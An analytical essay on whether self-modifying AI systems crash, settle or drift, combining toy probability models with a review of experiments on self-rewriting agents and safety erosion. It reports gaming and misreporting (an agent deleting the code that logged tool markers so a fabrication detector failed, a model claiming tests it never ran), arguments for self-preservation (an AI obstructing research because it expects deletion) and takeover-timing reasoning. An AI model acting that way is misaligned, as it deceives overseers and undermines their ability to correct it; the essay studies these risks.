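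Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving that the action is good, and it designs a faster successor with the same requirement and the same formal system. The AI knows that the successor will prove every action good before taking it. To approve the successor, the AI must infer "this action is good" from "the successor has a proof that this action is good". That inference relies on the general rule that the system cannot prove, so the AI cannot approve a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. It could check the successor's proofs one by one, but then it would gain little from having a more capable successor.

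The AI could approve a successor that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. If the first AI's system was ten levels stronger than the basic one, its line of successors would reach the basic system after ten generations. Yampolskiy mentions a related problem, the procrastination paradox, in which an AI may put off a change for ever, even after proving it desirable, because making it tomorrow would be as good as making it today.

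Turchin and Denkenberger list the Löb problem among the possible causes of a halt. Refusing to change seems the more natural result, since an AI that cannot prove its successor safe can still run its present version. An AI can avoid the obstacle by accepting good evidence instead of proof, as people do when they judge software and each other. It can then make progress again, but it can also make mistakes, and Tětek and colleagues showed that a slightly imperfect agent's losses can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Some changes need no general rule of trust. For example, an AI might prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one for every input.

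### Small changes and unseen risks

Critics of Salib have emphasized changes like that one. An AI could buy faster processors, add memory, improve its understanding of the world, or attach simple tools such as a calculator or a search engine without obviously threatening its goals. It could keep backups, change a little at a time and compare each version with the last. As it became more capable, it might learn how to make larger changes safely.

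Salib argues that copies of an AI could become its competitors if its goal refers to itself, such as maximizing the amount of metal that it bends personally. Faster hardware is relatively safe, but an AI that thought thousands of times faster would face different choices and might develop different priorities. Reaching that speed might also require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. His argument gives an AI more reason to avoid copying itself than to avoid ordinary upgrades, since an AI that ran twice as fast would be unlikely to become a different agent.

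Turchin identifies a weakness in backups. If an error gets into the description of the AI's final goal, the AI will not correct it, because it now has the new goal. An AI whose arithmetic is failing has good reason to restore yesterday's version, but one whose goals have changed would see the restoration as a threat to its new goals. Backups and tests therefore protect an AI's abilities much better than its values, unless something outside the AI compares the current version with the backup.

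An AI may also take the risk even though it sees the danger. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running a model once they have a better one, and he treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for the AI to build a successor quickly, because an AI that expects its makers to delete it next month loses little if the successor only roughly shares its goals.

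An AI could also improve itself without noticing the risk. Somebody might ask a narrow system to speed up some machine-learning code that happens to be its own. Another system might try random changes and keep whatever scored well. Salib replies that improvement by luck would be less reliable than deliberate research, which is true, but it could still happen. Raiden's faulty AIs seem especially likely to miss the risk, because an AI can refuse a dangerous change only if it can predict how the change would affect its goals, and several of Raiden's examples have defects in that ability.

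### Goals that protect themselves

Participants in forum discussions of AI have argued that drift tends to end on its own. They imagine an AI that keeps improving while its goals wander, until it is intelligent enough to lock its goals in place. Later it arrives by chance at goals that call for their own preservation, and it locks them in before another change can overwrite them. Somebody who did not care which goals won could therefore leave the problem of stability to the AI, but somebody who wanted a friendly AI could not, because people would have no obvious way of knowing which goals it would settle on.

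If Omohundro is right, nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal, so a drifting AI would probably already have a reason to protect its own. But it can't judge changes to itself as well as the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues. It would settle once its reasoning about itself became good enough, and it would keep whatever goals it had then.

People seem to be a counterexample, since their values shift throughout life without freezing or becoming extreme. One explanation from the same discussions is that other people keep them in check and that evolution made them robust. A very powerful AI might have neither protection. With such protections, its values could keep shifting within a safe range indefinitely. Yampolskiy suggests that all self-improving systems might instead converge on the same best possible design and stop changing because nothing is left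 to improve.

The settling argument is weak because it starts with an AI that improves consistently, which assumes that drift affects the AI's goals but not its competence. If the same careless rewriting also introduces bugs, the AI could crash before it settles, and the argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. Which happens first depends on how likely the AI is to settle or crash at each change.

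### A worked model of crashing and settling

In a simple model, an AI gains destructive weapons if it survives its 10th modification and interstellar probes if it survives its 40th. All the model's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the relevant chances for an AI of this kind.

Start with Raiden's idea that each change is more dangerous than the last, and let the chance of a crash at the k-th modification be 0.2% × k. The risk is 0.2% at the 1st modification, 2% at the 10th and 8% at the 40th. To find the share of AIs that survive n modifications, multiply the chances of surviving each one:

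(1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.004) × … × (1 − 0.002n)

This gives about 90% for n = 10 and about 19% for n = 40. The difference, about 71%, is the share of systems that gain weapons but crash before they gain probes, as the late-crash claim predicts.

That result depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk is ten times smaller at every step, 85% of AIs reach probes. If it is ten times larger, 69% crash before they gain weapons, and almost none reach probes. With weapons at modification 10 and probes at 40, no starting risk makes more than about 77% crash between the two. With the original risk but probes at modification 15, only 11% do. For most AIs to crash between weapons and probes, the risk must therefore be low enough that most survive the first 10 modifications, but high enough that most of those crash within the next 30.

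Suppose the AI can also settle, and that each modification carries a constant 4% chance of crashing, 1% chance of settling and 95% chance of continuing to drift. An AI that settles keeps gaining abilities but never crashes. Crashing is four times as likely as settling, so in the long run 80% of AIs crash and 20% settle. In general, if c is the chance of crashing at each modification and s is the chance of settling, the share that eventually settles is s/(s + c). The forum argument holds with certainty only if c is zero.

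The share of AIs that settle also depends on when settling becomes possible. In the forum argument, the AI settles only after it is intelligent enough to fix its goals. If that takes 20 modifications, only 44% of AIs are still running by then, and the share that ever settles falls from 20% to about 9%.

Greater ability might also make faults easier to repair. Suppose the crash risk starts at 4% and falls by a tenth of its current value with each modification, while the chance of settling stays at 1%. The long-run result is then almost the reverse, with 31% of AIs crashing and 69% settling.

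| Assumption | Crash before weapons | Crash between weapons and probes | Reach probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash risk 0.02% × k | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Crash risk 0.2% × k | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| Crash risk 2% × k | 69% | 31% | Almost none |
| Constant 4% crash risk, 1% settling | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Crash risk falling from 4%, 1% settling | 22% | 8% | 70% |

With easier repair, the 70% that reach probes are made up of about 25% that have settled and 45% that are still drifting. Those still drifting have kept their competence but not their values. Since backups protect ability better than goals, a capable AI that keeps drifting may be a more natural result of good engineering than one that crashes or settles.

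Some AIs can survive indefinitely even if repair is imperfect. Suppose no AI ever settles. If the crash risks at successive modifications add up to a finite total, some AIs never crash. In the example with easier repair, the risks add up to 40%, and about 67% of AIs never crash. If the total grows without limit, every AI eventually crashes, but this can take a very long time. For example, if the risk at the kth modification is 4% divided by k, the total has no limit, but about 56% of AIs would still be running after a million modifications.

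Refusal is a third way for the drift to end in the model. If the AI also has a 5% chance of giving up self-modification at each step, alongside the constant 4% and 1%, then half of all AIs eventually refuse. About 33% of all AIs refuse before they gain weapons and 17% afterwards, and the late-crash share falls from 38% to 13%. An AI that stops after gaining weapons remains dangerous. It can also keep building things, so it might still construct probes if it already knew how.

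Turchin argues that an AI that wants to take over should not improve itself if its chance of success now is greater than its chance after extensive improvement multiplied by its chance of surviving the improvement. Suppose its chance of success is 30% now and would be 60% after either 10 or 40 modifications. With the 0.2% × k risk, 10 modifications give it 60% × 90%, or about 54%, and 40 give it 60% × 19%, or about 11%. It should therefore accept 10 modifications but not 40. An AI that followed this rule might stop improving after it had weapons but before it crashed, if it knew the risks as precisely as the model specifies them.

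The model treats all AIs as equally fragile, which makes long survival look rarer than it may be. If half of them instead had a 7% risk of crashing at each modification and the other half had a 1% risk, the average would still be 4%. But if none of them settled, about 36% would survive 40 modifications, compared with 20% when every AI has the same 4% risk. Fragile designs tend to crash sooner, so the average risk among the survivors falls even if no individual AI becomes safer. Developers who keep repairing failures and building on the designs that lasted longest would strengthen this effect.

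## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code

The crash risks in the worked model were invented for illustration, but experiments on programs that rewrite themselves provide some real rates. Each program is an agent that combines a large language model, which does the reasoning, with ordinary code called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools and runs what it writes. In most of the experiments, the agent can rewrite only the scaffold.

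### An agent that edits itself while running

In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a program close to the kind of AI that Raiden had in mind, because it can change all of its own code, including the part that makes the changes. Unlike the Gödel machine, after which it is named, it does not have to prove that a change is an improvement. It uses monkey patching, in which a running program replaces its own functions in memory. At each step, the language model can read the agent's current code, test the agent on practice problems, write new code into memory or call the improvement routine again.

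The agent began with a simple method, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step. That method scores 28.0% on a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and the agent's final version scored 64.2%. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, the agent failed six times to improve its use of the language model, then discarded that approach and wrote an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle.

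Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimization trials on the mathematics problems to test how robust the process was. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials, and 14% ended with a worse agent than they started with. Only 4% terminated unexpectedly, typically because the agent had modified its own improvement routine and could no longer use it.

Of these figures, only the 4% measures crashes. If each trial ran for 30 rounds, the limit in the main experiments, 4% per trial is about 0.14% per round. If the trials averaged ten rounds, it is about 0.4%. With four terminations in 100 trials, the true rate per trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Raiden's argument requires the risk to rise from one round to the next, and the totals do not show whether it did.

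An error handler also protected the agent by stopping the current sequence of actions when an operation failed and passing the error message to the next round. Without the handler, the final score on the mathematics problems fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Yin and colleagues explain that language models often introduce errors into code, so an agent needs chances to fail and try again.

### How often a single change breaks an agent

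In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage done by individual changes to an agent's code. Their system starts with one coding agent, with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

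The best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. But only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run kept the basic ability to edit code. The other 39 or so of the 80 count as crashed here because they could neither solve the tasks nor modify themselves again.

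If an agent adopted every change without checking it, and each change independently had a 51.3% chance of leaving it working, its chance of surviving ten changes would be 0.513^10, or about 1 in 800. The run lasted for 80 iterations because the system discarded the broken agents and returned to earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the system removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.

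| Version | New agents able to edit code (SWE-bench) | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 32.5% | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent modifies itself | 32.5% | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | Not given | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive also discarded agents that could no longer edit code, so a broken agent could not end the run. But it had to continue from the latest working agent, even if that agent was much worse than its parent, and one bad change made later gains harder. Recovering from this kind of damage required a choice of earlier versions. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

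### Whether later versions break more often

If Raiden is right, agents late in a run should break more often than early ones. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found no such rise. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. With about 40 attempts in each half, this increase could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what Raiden predicts.

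Self-modification also seems to have made broken agents less common. On Polyglot, 75% of attempts produced a working agent when the agents modified themselves, compared with 23% when the original agent made all the changes. In both cases, only agents that had passed the code-editing test could become parents. Without that filter, later agents would also have to build on failed modifications.

The trend may depend on the language model's ability. *Dalek* (2026) summarises results for STOP, an earlier system in which a program that improves code is given its own code to improve. Average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. These results fit Raiden's picture of a self-correcting zone, except that the boundary here depends on programming ability rather than the soundness of the AI's goals.

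Even the successful changes were less targeted than the rising scores suggest. Rong He examined 145 changes that each followed a particular failed task, and only 12 of them fixed that task. About 16 would have done so if the changes were unrelated to the tasks that prompted them. In the full SWE-bench run, a typical change fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain per change was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

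Rong He then simulated the runs, assuming that changes have no effect on average and that the system keeps the lucky ones. The simulated median best score was 51% for the full system and 24% without an archive, close to the real scores of 50% and 23%. Selection among more or less random changes could therefore explain the whole improvement, although the simulation does not exclude other explanations.

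The run without an archive comes closest to a test without selection for quality, because every working agent replaced its parent regardless of score. Each change raised the score by 0.1 points on average, and the best score rose only from 20% to about 23% in 80 iterations. Among agents that still worked, harmful and helpful changes roughly cancelled out. This is evidence against a steady loss of competence, but it also suggests that progress in the full system came more from the outer program's selection of agents than from the agents' own judgement.

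### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues found one clear case of an agent gaming the measure used to score it. The language model in their system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a tool use when its input was very long. For example, it might report that it had run six tests and all had passed when it had run none. In a separate run of 150 iterations, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for reducing these fabrications. The scaffold inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool. A detector then searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers, which could appear there only if the model was imitating a tool.

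Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had deleted the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to alter them. It still invented tool results, but the detector could not find them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

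A test for broken agents would not catch this kind of failure, because agent 114 still ran and had the highest score in the archive. The limit on decline in Moser and colleagues' example does not apply either, since agent 114's score did not reflect its real performance. In a longer run, selection could spread such a change through the archive until somebody inspected the code.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

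Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to make this sort of gaming harder. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a way to score it, and improves the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving problems like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent studies the results and rewrites the research agent.

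The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system grades its final solutions on separate, hidden data. A rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its hidden grade is higher. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot win by using more resources. The hidden data mattered because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores.

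In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a commercial agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Some proposals were too buggy to receive a grade. In two further complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks that had not been used in the selection. The first four rows below show scores on held-out benchmarks, where higher is better. The last row shows the share of cases in which an agent gamed its measure, so lower is better.

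| Test | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather simulation) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
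| Gaming on code for graphics chips | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

For the last row, each agent had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. Srikanth and colleagues counted an agent as gaming if its program looked faster in isolation but crashed, or lost more than half of the gain, when they used it to train a real model. The gaming rate fell even though the selection process did not reward this. The test covered only 38 cases and does not show which rewrites lowered the rate, but it does not support the idea that gaming must grow with each round of self-modification.

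The rewrites also removed a cause of crashes. The original agent put the full history of its work into its prompts, which eventually exceeded the language model's input limit. This ended five of its runs on FML-Bench and 48 of its larger-budget runs on ALE-Bench. The step-85 agent used a short summary of earlier work instead and had no such failures. It also repaired a scoring program that had crashed on all of its test cases whenever one failed.

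Its code had nevertheless become hard to understand. One addition, a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice in the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which other parts are useful and which are leftovers. The dormant bugs that worry Yampolskiy could go unnoticed in code like this. A worse agent could also replace the current one because it scored well by luck, and every later rewrite would then build on it.

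Unlike Gödel Agent, AIDE² used a fixed, human-designed agent to make all the changes in its main run, so even a disastrous rewrite could not damage the program doing the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues also tested giving that job to the step-47 agent, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the job. Five accepted rewrites had not obviously harmed the step-47 agent's ability to modify an agent, though three runs are too few to show whether it had become better or worse.

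### Levelling off

Improvement in these systems slows more often than it gives way to collapse. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five recent language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 24 hours to improve a smaller agent. The models could rewrite the agent's scaffold and retrain its underlying model. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing more than four-fifths of the gap between the main starting agent and a stronger reference agent. Xiao and colleagues examined 28 runs that had passed a check for cheating and improved on the starting agent. In 25 of them, the first gain was the largest. The first new version typically delivered about three-quarters of the total improvement.

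*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with most automatic self-improvement loops leveling off quickly, some after only a few rounds. This could be partly due to how researchers measure progress. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that gains on a test with a maximum score must eventually shrink. An agent that scores 50% can gain at most another 50 points. The score limit can't be the main reason in *CoEvoBench*, where most agents stopped far below the maximum. On the tasks that involved operating a computer terminal, even the best researcher model's agents averaged 24%.

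These results resemble the limits on self-improvement that Yampolskiy described but are not evidence for a crash. The models in *CoEvoBench* also improved a separate agent, not themselves, so a mistake could not impair their ability to make the next change.

### Why tests, archives and rollback matter so much

The low crash rates come largely from these protections. Let p be the chance that a change disables the agent, and q the share of disabled versions that a test catches before they replace the working one. If the system keeps the old version whenever the new one fails the test, the risk of a crash at each change falls from p to p × (1 − q).

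At the Darwin Gödel Machine's failure rate of 48.7% per change, a lineage that doesn't test its changes has practically no chance of surviving 80 of them. If a test caught 99% of the disabled versions, the risk per change would fall to about 0.49%, and about 68% of lineages would survive. If it caught 99.9%, about 96% would survive. A system whose changes are very unreliable can therefore still last a long time if it detects its failures.

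An archive protects against some of the failures that the test misses. If a disabled version enters the archive, it wastes the attempts that start from it, but the other versions remain available. If a fault stays hidden for many generations, a single recent backup may already contain it, but a full archive probably includes a version from before the fault appeared.

The same idea is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces it to the "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s, which undid self-modifications that were not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Eurisko, an early self-improving program, had no adequate substitute for this check, so its user had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand.

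All of this depends on the agent leaving the protective software alone. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², the agents could not modify the rules that decide which versions to keep. Gödel Agent could modify its improvement routine, and its terminations typically resulted from those changes. Some newer systems allow more self-modification, such as Hyperagents, which *Dalek* describes as a system in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. An AI in full control of its own code could likewise change its own protections. It would have good reason to keep its tests and backups working, but one careless change to them could leave every later change unprotected.

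### Applying the results to more powerful AI

The language model stayed the same in Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and AIDE² used a fixed model in each loop, so even the worst rewrite left the part that does most of the reasoning intact. Ren and colleagues say changes to a scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model. An AI that retrained its own model could damage the judgement it needs to notice a mistake, and self-training can also weaken a model's safety training. Keeping the model fixed also limited value drift, because an agent could change its instructions and tools but could not change any preferences its language model had learned.

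The runs were also short, with at most 150 iterations, and many of the changes were modest, such as letting an agent replace one passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Nobody knows how many such changes would equal one of the large redesigns that Raiden imagined. The runs would not have exposed a fault that appears only after thousands of changes or only in a far more capable agent.

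The agents had little opportunity to destroy anything outside their own code. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in isolated environments with strict time limits, and a separate program started each new version and determined whether to keep it. A change that disabled an agent caused only one failed attempt. If an AI controlled the computers that stored its backups, the same mistake could also destroy the backups. None of these experiments measured how often that would happen.

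## Experiments on whether values fail before abilities do

Experiments with fixed language models show little about values. Other researchers have measured how self-modification affects whether an agent keeps to safety limits, such as refusing to write malicious software. The early-crash claim holds only if an agent with bad values loses its competence before it can do much damage. If the agent loses its restraint but keeps its skill, self-modification makes it more dangerous.

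An agent's ability could rise while its safety falls, or both could fall together. An agent could also behave erratically while still being able to do its tasks, which is the nearest measurable counterpart to the "insane" AI that Raiden imagined. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also treats loss of skill and loss of safety as separate outcomes.

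### Safety before and after self-modification

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their language model, memory, tools or workflow (the fixed sequence of steps they follow). For three of these four kinds of change, it compared the agents' safety before and after.

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero, four versions | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
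| Model | Absolute-Zero Coder, 7 billion parameters | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | SEAgent | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Its safety declined even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models that Shao and colleagues tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and its rate of unsafe actions on phishing websites rose from 18% to 71%. Recognising a phishing site is partly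 a skill, so the rise may reflect a loss of ability as well as of restraint.

SE-Agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. Its model never changed, but adding those notes to its instructions cut its refusals by nearly half. In a related test, Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of past actions and their ratings. GPT-5 and several others chose what had earned high ratings over what the user needed in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, no model did so. One medical assistant told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because earlier patients had responded well to reassurance.

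Memory could also cause a sudden change. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's safety was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted refunds as a general way to please customers.

AFlow searched for a better coding workflow over 20 rounds. The workflow it found writes three solutions, then combines them or chooses one. This final step favoured detailed solutions, and when a user asked for malware, the most detailed solution was often the most harmful.

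The results for tools are harder to interpret as a change in values. In 25 test cases, agents created a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average they acted unsafely about 66% of the time. They were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best model refused only 7% of the infected projects, but it refused 69% when its instructions told it to check for danger, which suggests that it had much of the necessary skill but did not use it unprompted.

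These comparisons do not directly show whether the agents became better at their work. Shao and colleagues chose other researchers' methods for raising performance, and they selected the AFlow workflow that did best on ordinary coding problems. The malware test offers a partial check, because its judge gives low scores to irrelevant or unfinished code. Before optimization, AFlow's agent refused 36.3% of the requests and succeeded at 54.4%, or about 85% of those it did not refuse. Afterwards it refused 5.6% and succeeded at 83.1%, or about 88% of those it did not refuse. On this test, safety fell while ability held steady or rose.

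### Safety and skill in the same agents

An agent can behave differently each time it tries a task, so a lower safety score after self-modification does not prove that the modification caused any particular failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) addressed this by pairing each self-modifying agent with a similar one that could not change itself. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each self-modifying assistant did five everyday tasks and could revise its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. Das and colleagues then froze it and gave both assistants five new tasks that they could complete safely.

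Across 720 tests with three recent models, the self-modifying assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed ones. The self-modifying assistants had safety failures in 43.9% of the tests, and the fixed ones had none. For example, one assistant had written a tool that hid private details only if asked to.

The fixed assistant's zero failures are largely a product of the method. Das and colleagues kept tests that the fixed assistant handled safely, then rewrote them up to five times to find a version that only the self-modifying assistant failed. Including the discarded versions, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed ones failed 833 (24%). That difference is much smaller, but far too large to be chance. About a quarter of the 316 failures in the main tests were hallucinations, in which the assistant stated as fact something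 its records did not support, and these could equally count as failures of ability.

The experiment's design helps explain why ability rose while safety fell. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed a task and could try again, but they never saw their safety scores. The feedback therefore corrected many changes that made an assistant less useful, but none that only made it less safe. Like backups, such feedback protects an AI's abilities better than its values. AFlow had the same imbalance because it selected workflows by their coding results.

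The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two further reasons to expect safety to erode before abilities when a model retrains itself. Safety training depends on a few of the many directions in which a model's parameters can change, and further training easily disturbs them. Safety training can also make a model slightly worse at reasoning, so a process that selects for performance tends to discard it. The survey also describes an "alignment tipping process", in which small losses accumulate until safety collapses.

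Sometimes a model's safety score falls only because its ability has risen. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. Every model became less safe. GPT-4o, for instance, carried out 37% of a set of harmful browser tasks without the memories and 50% with them. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the content of the memories caused the increase.

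Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the memories had encouraged the agent to act by showing it how to complete similar tasks. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly. Before that, the agent had seemed safe because its formatting errors blocked the harmful task. Its incompetence had prevented harm, much as in the early-crash claim, but only until it gained a little experience.

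### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to put a number on the relation between gains in ability and drift. They had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, improve its work over as many as 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, truthful answers to misleading questions, and school mathematics. After each cycle they calculated a Goal Drift Index, their own measure, from four signals:

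0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the statistical distribution of outputs + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

They fitted the weights to human judgements of drift in a small set of trial runs and treated an index above 0.44 as a warning to stop.

| Task type | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
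| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

Drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. The earliest gains came with little drift, and later ones came with more. Across the three task types, however, the largest gain came with the least drift and the smallest gain with the most. This ordering could be due to chance, because the differences in drift are small compared with the variation between tasks, which had a standard deviation of about 0.12. All 170 violations of rules that the model was supposed to keep occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of them were fabrications.

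These results fit rising ability with modest drift, but they are weak evidence about goals. The index measures changes in text. If a model replaces a faulty program with a working one, the index rises because the meaning and structure of the answer change, even though the model is still trying to solve the same problem. The experiment also could not have revealed runaway drift, because a run ended when the index passed its threshold. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

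### Cases in which both decline

Das and colleagues measured the clearest case of ability and safety falling together. They tested nine combinations of a model and a part that it could modify. In one combination, when Kimi K2.5 revised its own tools, task completion fell by 12.5 percentage points and the agent committed safety failures that the fixed version of the agent avoided. The tools it wrote suited the tasks it had practised on and were less useful on others. In the other eight combinations, completion rose by 2.5 to 33.8 points.

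Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that decline is unavoidable in an isolated society of agents that learn only from each other. They describe safety failures on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as well as failures of competence, in which agents agreed on false beliefs and fell into repetitive loops. The paper is therefore the best candidate for a general account of safety and competence both declining. However, the observations from Moltbook are qualitative, and the general claim rests on a proof.

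The proof uses a standard result called the data processing inequality. If each generation learns only from the one before, it cannot contain more information about an outside source than its predecessor did:

I(safety standard; generation t + 1) ≤ I(safety standard; generation t)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. The inequality shows that this amount cannot increase, but it could stay the same, so the inequality does not establish a decline. Wang and colleagues add that each generation trains on a limited sample of text, and safe behaviour missing from the sample is not reinforced. Over many generations, that could cause real losses.

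The same reasoning applies to anything the agents know about the outside world. An isolated society could gradually forget medicine as well as human values, but still improve at chess or programming, where it can check its own answers. It might therefore become unsafe while getting very good at breaking into computers. The argument also stops applying once the agents can observe the world, as an AI acquiring weapons would have to. Observation would keep its knowledge of physics up to date but give it no reason to return to its original values.

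### Erratic failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently producing the wrong result or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as the mistakes lose any consistent direction.

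On programming problems, the agent's code scored 1 for each automatic test it passed and 0 for each one it failed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. An agent that always fails the test therefore has an incoherence of 0, and one that fails it one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9. High incoherence on this measure means that the agent is failing at something it can usually do, which indicates that its behavior is erratic but its ability is intact.

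Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This could have been because hard tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent.

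Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

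Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. But they add that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, greater ability will reduce its random errors and leave it consistently pursuing that objective.

This gives some support to Raiden's picture of a powerful AI that acts senselessly. An erratic AI could be skilled enough to obtain a dangerous technology and then misuse it without any stable purpose, as the late-crash claim requires. But none of these models modified itself. Their incoherence grew as an attempt got longer and disappeared when the attempt ended, so the experiment does not show that each rewrite makes the next version more erratic. A self-modifying agent, by contrast, could preserve an erratic decision by writing it into its code.

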